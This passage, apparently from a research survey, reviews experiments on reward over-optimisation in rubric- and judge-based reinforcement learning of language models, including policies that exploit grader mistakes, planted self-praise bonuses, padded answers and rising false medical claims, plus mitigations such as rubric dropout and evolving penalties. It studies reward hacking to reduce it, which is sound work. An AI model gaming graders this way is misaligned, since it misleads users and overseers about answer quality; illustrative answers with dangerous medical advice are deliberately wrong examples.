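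| Chen and colleagues | Claims checked by web search | Factual precision and number of supported claims |
| Luo and colleagues | Claims checked by web search | Precision and detail combined |
| Li and colleagues (KLCF) | Claims checked against retrieved evidence | Factual precision and number of supported claims |

Only the last three experiments measured factual accuracy across whole answers. GPQA adds some evidence for two of the rubric experiments, but it tests only whether a policy picks the correct option for each question. The HealthBench results show that gold answers help a judge train policies that score well on physicians' rubrics, but they don't show how many false statements remain in the policies' answers.

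The claim-checking results are also uncertain, because a search may miss evidence for a true claim or return a page that repeats a false one. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 per answer for human checking and call this prohibitive. At that price, checking 250 answers from before training and 250 from after would cost about $2,000, which seems modest for an experiment that used more than 70 high-end GPUs.

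## Experiments in which the model exploits the grader's mistakes

When a policy's rewards rise, it may be writing better answers or exploiting mistakes in the grader that let poor answers score well. The training score can't distinguish the two, so researchers regularly score samples of the policy's answers with a second, stronger grader whose scores aren't used to update the policy. If the training score keeps rising while the second grader's score falls, the policy has probably begun to exploit the training grader.

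The audit grader usually costs too much to supply the training rewards. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and audited them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. They look at whether each grader's score curve rises or falls and ignore the size of the gap between the curves. If the audit grader marks every answer ten points too low, its curve moves down but keeps its shape, so a fixed bias can't make the audit score fall while the training score rises.

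If the audit grader is biased against some feature of the policy's writing, the audit score can fall even when the answers are no less accurate. For example, if the grader gives longer answers lower scores, the audit score will fall as the policy's answers grow longer. Researchers can reduce this risk by using several audit graders from different developers and by reading the answers.

### The rise and fall of the audit score

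Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of the small models, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, and checked its answers with the large model's scores.

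The audit score first rose and then fell. The team described both curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, with the starting model's score set to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast the audit score improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the score is $\beta d$. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the audit score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and returns to its starting level when $d$ is 7.4.

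For best-of-N, the team chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per question, then used it to correctly predict results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the very start of training because its slope there would be infinite.

Larger reward models delayed the fall. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same for every reward model size, but $\beta$ shrank as size increased. In the made-up example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

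More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave much better results, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work never found an explicit formula for the effect of data.

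Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its audit score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. A drift penalty slowed the policy's movement, but the audit score at any given distance was the same with or without it, so the penalty did no more than stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

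Their analysis also helps explain which grading errors make the audit score fall. Suppose that the training score is the audit score plus independent random noise, and that the audit score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers whose training score is one point higher then raises the audit score by half a point on average. Such noise reduces the gain from optimisation but never turns it into a loss. A falling audit score therefore suggests that the grader's errors favour particular kinds of answer, and the mathematics of GRPO also predicts trouble from errors of this kind.

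Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula used for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits DPO and related methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

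All these audits measured general preference, and none of the runs used GRPO. They establish a pattern to look for, but a developer can't use their numbers to decide how long to train on factual questions.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

Researchers usually choose a grader by testing candidates on fixed answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) examined whether the graders that score highest on such tests also train the best policies. Its audit grader was a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as the labels, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

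The team then trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on additional story pairs labelled by the audit grader. At each size, they trained one judge by imitation to output only a verdict and another with GRPO to write out its reasoning before the verdict. On fixed story pairs, the reasoning judge's verdicts matched the audit grader's more often at every size.

The order mostly reversed in training. The policies learned through online DPO, in which the judge repeatedly picks the better of two fresh answers. In seven of eight matched settings, the judge that gave only a verdict produced the policy with the higher peak audit rating. The average difference over all eight was 126 Elo points, enough for the higher-rated policy to win about two thirds of direct comparisons. The policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60 for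 the others.

Among successive versions of a single reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. This may be because the accuracy test used stories written by people, while during training the judge compared the policy's own stories, which became less and less like human-written ones. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two types of judge also differed in how they had learned.

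Larger judges were a safer choice than more accurate ones. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 under a verdict-only judge of the same size, 1549 under an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 under a 14-billion-parameter judge. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the largest.

The audit may be unreliable. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line, yet the audit grader rated that policy highly. The audit grader may have had weaknesses too. It belonged to the same model family as the judges and, like the judges that appeared to do best, gave verdicts without reasoning. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only policy's story in only 42. The result therefore suggests that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a grader, but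 it is weak evidence that reasoning makes a grader worse. It also comes from creative writing, where the judge has no gold answer to check against.

### False credit when a rubric supplies the reward

The same divergence appears even when rubrics break the judgement into smaller parts. Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations. The audit score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. In a science run, the audit score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

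By the end of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the criteria and the audit grader accepted 48.7%. The published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini credited about 81% of the criteria that the audit grader judged unmet. On answers from an untrained policy, its results against a panel of stronger models imply a rate of about 15%, assuming 30% of the criteria were met. The two comparisons used different rubrics and reference graders, so training may not account for the whole difference. But a grader that credits 81% of unmet criteria and 95% of met ones gives, on average, only 0.14 more credit for meeting a criterion than for failing to meet it.

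Late in training, the answers had become mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Cut-off answers may explain part of the fall in the science score.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the policy's new credit was false. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. The same panel of three stronger models as in their tests on fixed answers supplied the audit score. At each checkpoint, 25 steps apart, the exploitation rate is

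$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the policy's answer on anaphylaxis newly earns credit for muscle (weight 1.0), thigh (0.7) and calling an ambulance (0.7), but the whole panel finds that the answer doesn't mention the thigh. The rate for that answer is 0.7 out of 2.4, or 29%.

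| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader in medicine, the larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

The rate covers only new credits, and it is conservative because all three panel members must reject a criterion. However, if the grader accepts an unmet criterion at one checkpoint, rejects it at the next, and later accepts it again, the credit counts as new each time it returns. These repeated credits make up a larger share of the total as real improvements become rarer, so the rate could rise somewhat even without more exploitation.

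The other scores leave little doubt that the model exploited the grader, but they also show real progress. In training with the weak medical grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training score kept rising. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations marked by GPT-4.1, the same policy rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% over the last 250 steps, which was still much better than before training. (The paper describes this fall as losing 25% of the gain, but its figures give 19%.)

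### Three ways to earn credit for nothing

The team collected 53,447 cases of false credit from the four main runs and had language models describe and sort them. The cases fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here show how each kind would look on the anaphylaxis question.

| Mistake by the grader | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives the outer thigh as the site and advises a second dose after five minutes if there is no improvement | B, which has no second dose |
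| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that adrenaline goes into muscle | "Use an adrenaline auto-injector." |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | Gives the outer thigh as the site | E, which gives the upper arm |

Mistakes on compound criteria are the easiest to fix. In nearly all of them, the grader accepted one element when the criterion required two, so developers could avoid many of these mistakes by splitting the criterion in two. Mistakes on implied content include giving credit for a recommendation without the required explanation, such as advice to lie flat that doesn't say why. Loose matching harms factual accuracy the most because it can reward a false statement. In most of those cases, the grader checked only that the answer was on the right topic.

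GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies were producing more of the same errors, so a developer who studies a grader's mistakes early in a run can expect to see the same types later.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether credit depends on the required content. It took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required but leave general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini retained 93.1% of its awards and GPT-5.4-mini retained 95.0%. The required content made some difference, but most of the credit did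 not depend on it.

A single mistake of this kind can reverse the direction of a GRPO update. Answer C is only "Give adrenaline as soon as possible", and in the original group its reward of 0.25 gave it an advantage of −0.63. If the grader treats injection into the muscle of the thigh as implied and credits both facts, C's reward rises to 0.75. Its advantage rises to +0.33, and B's falls from +0.63 to +0.33. Training then reinforces C, which omits the muscle and the thigh, as much as B, which includes them.

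### Planting a mistake on purpose

In ordinary training runs, the grader's mistakes overlap and nobody knows in advance what they are. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known mistake at a time. They gave each answer an ordinary rubric score and added 0.5 if it had a particular feature: specific words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself.

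A bonus of this size can outweigh correct facts. Answer D recommends an antihistamine and earns nothing under the four-fact rubric. If D added "This is a complete and accurate answer", the bonus for self-praise would raise its score to 0.5, above the 0.25 that answer C earns for naming the right drug.

The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on health conversations from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They did eight runs, one for each combination of four features and two datasets. In six runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the rubric score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run.

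Exploitation seems to have begun sooner when the feature already appeared in good answers. For the first 60 steps, the team divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. In the two runs where this ratio was lowest, 0.53 and 0.57, exploitation began at steps 478 and 460. In the three where it was above 0.9, exploitation began by step 116. A feature common in good answers becomes more common whenever GRPO reinforces those answers, even before the bonus matters much. This mechanism is plausible and suggests that the exploits that are hardest to notice may also spread fastest, but six runs are too few to establish a rule.

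No exploitation appeared when the grader rewarded blessings in instruction-following or the fixed format in health conversations. The team's explanation is that the policy rarely wrote such things in those settings and would have needed longer to discover the reward. GRPO can't teach facts the policy never states for the same reason. A run without visible exploitation therefore doesn't show that the grader is sound, because a longer run or a different starting model might expose the weakness.

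The damage depended on which bonus was planted. Training without a planted bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, well below the untrained model. It ended at 44.4 with the bonus for specific words and 43.2 with the bonus for blessings. On a separate test of instruction-following, all three policies that exploited a bonus when trained on VerInstruct did worse than the untrained model. A language model also produced the "clean" rubric score in these experiments, so that score may have had biases that the team did not plant.

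### Stronger graders and earlier stopping

Replacing the grader had the clearest benefit in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The best checkpoint trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 29.3%, so stopping that run at its best checkpoint would not have closed the gap. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, and between 15% and 28% of the newly earned credit was still false. A better grader also cannot fix a rubric that leaves out something important.

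Stopping near the peak is cheaper, but it requires some way to locate the peak. Running an audit panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so the team looked for a signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers without the rubric, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$, and with it, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$:

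$$\Delta=\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{cond}}$$

The difference is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without, $\Delta$ is about −0.22. $\Delta$ moves towards zero as training teaches the policy to answer as though it had the rubric, and stops doing so when training starts to teach it something else.

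This method works only if the policy writes good answers when it can read the rubric. It did so in the weak-grader runs. In medicine, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, about twice the policy's best score without the rubric. Across the four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, because curves that both rise and then flatten are often highly correlated.

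Stopping when $\Delta$ peaked gave only a small benefit in absolute terms. For the three sizes of policy trained on medicine with GPT-4o-mini, the panel score at that point was at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint's. The checkpoint with the highest training score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. The team trained each configuration only once. The signal would matter more in a run that collapsed, like Yang and colleagues' science run, but no one has reported testing it in that case.

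### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* makes exploits less reliable by removing a random share of the criteria at each training step and calculating the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. A policy that has learned to satisfy one criterion with a stock phrase then earns the reward only when that criterion is in use. The method needs no extra calls to the grader.

All the answers in a group must face the same criteria. Otherwise, the software might score answer B only on whether it advises a second dose and answer C only on whether it names adrenaline, and C would win even though B contains more of the facts. With a shared selection, dropping each criterion with probability $f$ shrinks every answer's expected lead over the group average by the same factor, $1-f$, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. What dropout adds is noise, with a variance for answer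 $i$ of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. The noise is greatest for an answer that owes its lead to one heavily weighted criterion, and smaller for one that is slightly better on many. This might slow the learning of narrow tricks more than broad improvement, though Yang and colleagues present it as an intuition and not as an established cause.

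The table gives audit scores on the outside benchmarks. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Peak without dropout | Late average without dropout | Late average, about 30% dropped | Late average, about 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
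| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science for the largest policy. It slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the largest policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In every row, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better policy than training longer with dropout. The peak is the best of about 30 noisy measurements, so it is slightly overstated, but by too little to explain a ten-point difference.

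The medical gains are also uncertain. The team repeated only one configuration, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped, and the two runs had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1. That three-point difference between identical recipes is larger than most of the medical improvements in the table. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are more convincing because they are larger.

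Dropping too many criteria removes the advantage. With 60% of them gone, the largest medical policy scored half a point below the ordinary run. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group did even worse, scoring 1.2 points below the ordinary run. The policy may be learning to exploit those criteria.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a block. Reported late scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout, but the 2.8 comes from one pair of runs in the repeated configuration. In the other pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

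### Requiring evidence and penalising habits

Fan and Yoon changed what counts as meeting a criterion. Their judge gives three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the answer fulfils the requirement, coverage whether it contains the required information or action, and support whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. A criterion earns only as much credit as its lowest score allows:

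$$\text{credit}=\min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

If the judge gives answer C an overly generous 0.9 for satisfying the thigh criterion but 0.1 for coverage, C earns the lower score, 0.1. Answer E covers the injection site but names the wrong one, so a low satisfaction score should limit its credit. The rule depends on the judge detecting in one score an error it missed in the other. A judge that treats "adrenaline" as implying "thigh" when scoring satisfaction could do the same when scoring coverage.

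The full method also limits the reward for answers with unsupported claims anywhere in the text, and it revises the rubric during training. As a further check, a small reading model tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the relevant facts using only the policy's answer. Compared with GRPO under a fixed judge, the method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with fixed answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, depending on the model. It raised scores on HealthBench-Hard by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The PubMedQA result is encouraging because persuasive wording can't make a wrong answer match the fixed one, but the gains come from the full method and don't show how much the evidence rule contributed.

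Another approach is to penalise bad patterns after they appear in the policy's answers. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used preference-trained reward models for counselling and creative writing. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers with their scores and may write one new penalty for a pattern that the reward model seems to favour. A judge checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty is removed from the list when the policy stops triggering it.

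Policies trained without penalties came to begin about 60% of counselling replies with "Okay" and to use the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. The reward model's scores rose throughout training, but scores on outside benchmarks eventually fell. With penalties, the average late in training was 3.84 instead of 3.39 on MindEval, a test of mental health support, and 60.8 instead of 56.0 on a creative writing test. The penalties also raised the best checkpoints' scores, from 3.69 to 3.92 and from 58.9 to 62.1, so they did more than delay the decline.

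Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but the policy still exploited it. They got better results when they combined the retrained model with evolving penalties.

Penalties of this kind suit faults that recur across many answers, such as an overused word or a stock opening. A false fact is harder to catch because the answer containing it can look normal. If the grader wrongly accepts the upper arm as the injection site, for example, the model that writes the penalties can catch the mistake only if it can identify the correct site. Giving that model the gold answers would be a natural extension for factual training, since it could then check for factual errors as well as repeated patterns.

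## Experiments in which the gold answer or rubric leaves things out

A grader can apply its standard without a single mistake and still reward bad answers, because the gold answer or rubric may leave out things that matter. Add two more answers to the anaphylaxis example:

- F. "Inject adrenaline into the muscle of the outer thigh, and repeat after five minutes if there is no improvement. Keep the patient standing. There is no need for an ambulance. If breathing becomes difficult, give an antihistamine."
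- G. "Call 999 and lay the patient flat."

The original rubric counts only gold facts. Response F contains all four, followed by three pieces of false and dangerous advice, so it scores 1.0, higher than B, which has three of the facts and no errors. Response G is true and useful but contains none of the four facts, so it scores 0, the same as D, which recommends an antihistamine and waiting.

Subtracting a penalty for false claims changes the order. With $g$ gold facts present, $n$ false claims and a penalty of $\lambda$ for each, the reward is

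$$R=\frac{g}{4}-\lambda n$$

| Answer | Gold facts | False claims | No penalty | Penalty of 0.25 | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

Any penalty above one twelfth gives B a higher reward than F, but GRPO may still reinforce F. If these four answers form a group, F's advantage is 1.26 without a penalty. With a penalty of 0.25 it falls to 0.28, which is still positive because the group contains two worse answers. With a penalty of 0.5, F's advantage falls to −0.48 and G's rises to 0.29.

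Without a penalty for false claims, the policy gains from adding any claim that might match a gold fact. A right-or-wrong reward creates the same incentive to guess on short questions, and a penalty limits it in the same way. If a gold fact earns 0.25 and a false claim loses 0.25, adding a claim raises the expected reward only when the claim is more likely to be right than wrong. But a penalty alone also discourages useful advice that the rubric leaves out. Advice to call 999, for example, earns nothing under this rubric, so including it can only lower the reward.

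To apply the penalty, the grader also needs knowledge that the gold answer doesn't contain. It can tell that E's "upper arm" contradicts the gold answer's "outer thigh", but the four gold facts don't cover posture, ambulances or antihistamines. If the grader treated every unlisted claim as false, G would score the same as D. To distinguish G from D, the grader needs its own medical knowledge, a guideline, or evidence from a search, as in the experiments that checked each claim of a long answer.

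### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical training run graded by GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two graders. They compared the final policy's answers to 500 questions with those of the starting model. Their panel of three stronger models judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and gave each an overall score. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

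Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions, while judges without it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The team then took majority verdicts and excluded ties, which left 432 questions. On 304 of these, the judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy and the judges without it preferred the starting model.

| Rating without the rubric | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
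|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual correctness scale, a 5 is given for one or two wrong claims and a 3 for three or four, so the fall of 0.85 means about one more wrong claim per answer.

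The judges were instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one, which probably influenced the overall verdict. This rule is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the starting model, whose answers were much shorter. The factual scale also counts errors without accounting for the number of true claims in an answer.

A stronger grader reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

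The effect was weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, judges using its physician-written rubrics preferred the trained policy on 68% of questions, and judges without the rubrics preferred the starting model on 57%. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points and factual correctness by 0.42. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That could explain why judges with and without the rubrics agreed more often, but it can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the judges who gave those ratings didn't see the rubrics and the policy hadn't trained on them. The HealthBench questions may have led the policy to pad its answers less.

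### Criteria that mostly reward adding things

The rubrics used in training probably explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions by what the judge has to check.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met by starting model | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
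| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five rows reward an answer for containing something and carry 90.2% of the weight. The last two carry 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fits neither group. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say.

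The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, which it can add to almost any medical answer without more medical knowledge. It also met more of the criteria that require a specific statement. These are harder to satisfy with stock phrases, so some of the gain probably reflects more complete medical content.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given question, answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more wrong claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were wrong had almost exactly zero correlation with the number of criteria met, so the policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. At a 10% error rate, for example, an answer with 20 claims has two errors on average, and one with 55 claims has five or six. The additional errors still leave a patient who acts on the answer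 worse off.

These correlations don't establish that the rubric's balance caused the longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't repeat the run with more weight on avoiding errors, which they name as a next step. They trained each configuration only once and used language models for all judgements of quality. Doctors might weigh completeness against length differently.

### Questions with more than one right answer

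A single gold answer can leave out other correct answers. Suppose the question is "Name a country that borders France", the gold answer is "Spain", and the policy samples Spain, Belgium, Italy and Germany. A grader that requires a match gives 1 to Spain and 0 to the others. GRPO then assigns Spain an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other three correct answers −0.58, so training pushes the policy towards answering "Spain" every time.

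Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, tried to loosen this hold in methods that, like VeriFree, have no separate grader and reward the policy for finding the gold answer probable. Let $r(y)$ be the average probability that the policy gives to each token of answer $y$ after its written reasoning. With $y^*$ for the gold answer and $y$ for the policy's own, the reward is

$$R=\alpha\,r(y^*)+\beta\,\Delta\;\mathbb{1}\!\left[\Delta\le\frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\right],\qquad \Delta=\max\big(r(y^*)-r(y),\,0\big)$$

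The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how far the policy's answer may depart from the gold answer. The second term is a bonus for an answer that is somewhat less probable than the gold answer. The idea is that reasoning that makes the gold answer probable has usually led the policy to a correct answer too, perhaps with different wording.

The formula includes no check for this. For example, with made-up values of $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.2$ and $\gamma=2$, suppose the gold answer is "adrenaline" and has a probability of 0.6. If the policy writes "epinephrine", which is also correct, with a probability of 0.5, the reward is 0.50. If it writes "antihistamine", which is wrong, with a probability of 0.4, the difference is still within the limit and the reward is higher, at 0.52.

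The results give limited support for the method. Huang and colleagues compared it with RLPR, which uses the same probability reward without the bonus. On six reasoning benchmarks, the average rose from 50.0 to 51.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 38.1 to 38.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Almost all of the Qwen gain came from AIME 24, a set of competition math problems, where the score rose from 16.3 to 23.3. Each AIME problem has one correct answer, so the gain there can't come from accepting several. Writing scores, where many answers are acceptable, rose by 3.35 points.

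To test diversity directly, the team also had DeepSeek-V3 reword the gold answers. The policy trained with the bonus gave the reworded versions a higher probability than the RLPR policy did. This shows more tolerance for rewording, such as "epinephrine" in place of "adrenaline", but the test didn't include different answers that are also correct, such as Belgium in place of Spain. Developers can list every accepted answer to a question like that one, but not to a request for open-ended advice.

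### Adding criteria during training

One response to an incomplete rubric is to extend it when the policy's answers reveal a gap. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid still gets full marks. An answer that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets the same score, because the rubric gives no credit for that point.

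The OnlineRubrics method works inside GRPO. Before each update, it takes eight answers from the current policy and pairs each with an answer from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria join the human-written ones for that question.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on how wrong an update can be. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the gradient under all the criteria, $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the gradient under the listed ones, and $w_m$ the weight of missing criterion $m$. Then

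$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_m |w_m|$$

The more weight the missing criteria carry, the further the update can be from the right direction. Adding a true criterion lowers the limit on this error. But the derivation assumes that every listed criterion belongs in the true reward and that the grader applies it correctly, so it doesn't cover false criteria written by o3-mini. It also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

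The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on general and expert questions. The table shows results for the version whose comparison answers come from the previous step's policy.

| Test | Starting model | Human-written rubrics | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out general rubrics | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4% |
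| Held-out expert rubrics | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.7% | 36.2% | 38.1% |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed opponent. The added criteria raised the win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. Training on the human-written rubrics alone produced no gain after the adjustment, which fits what Mahmoud and colleagues found about length. On GPQA-Diamond, the added criteria improved the score by about four questions out of 198.

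Some of the new criteria target padding, such as one that requires the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". The method did better than adding a fixed set of general requirements to every rubric, which suggests that question-specific criteria matter. However, none of these tests measures the number of false statements in long answers.

The pairs also limit which criteria o3-mini can write, because its instructions forbid criteria that don't come from one of the two answers. If both answers leave out the second dose of adrenaline, o3-mini has no basis for a criterion about it. If one answer keeps the patient standing and the other lays the patient flat, o3-mini will detect the difference, but it needs medical knowledge to tell which is right.

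### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that gaps in a rubric do the most harm when it is used to score the best answers. They compare strong answers with one another and write criteria that distinguish excellent answers from good ones.

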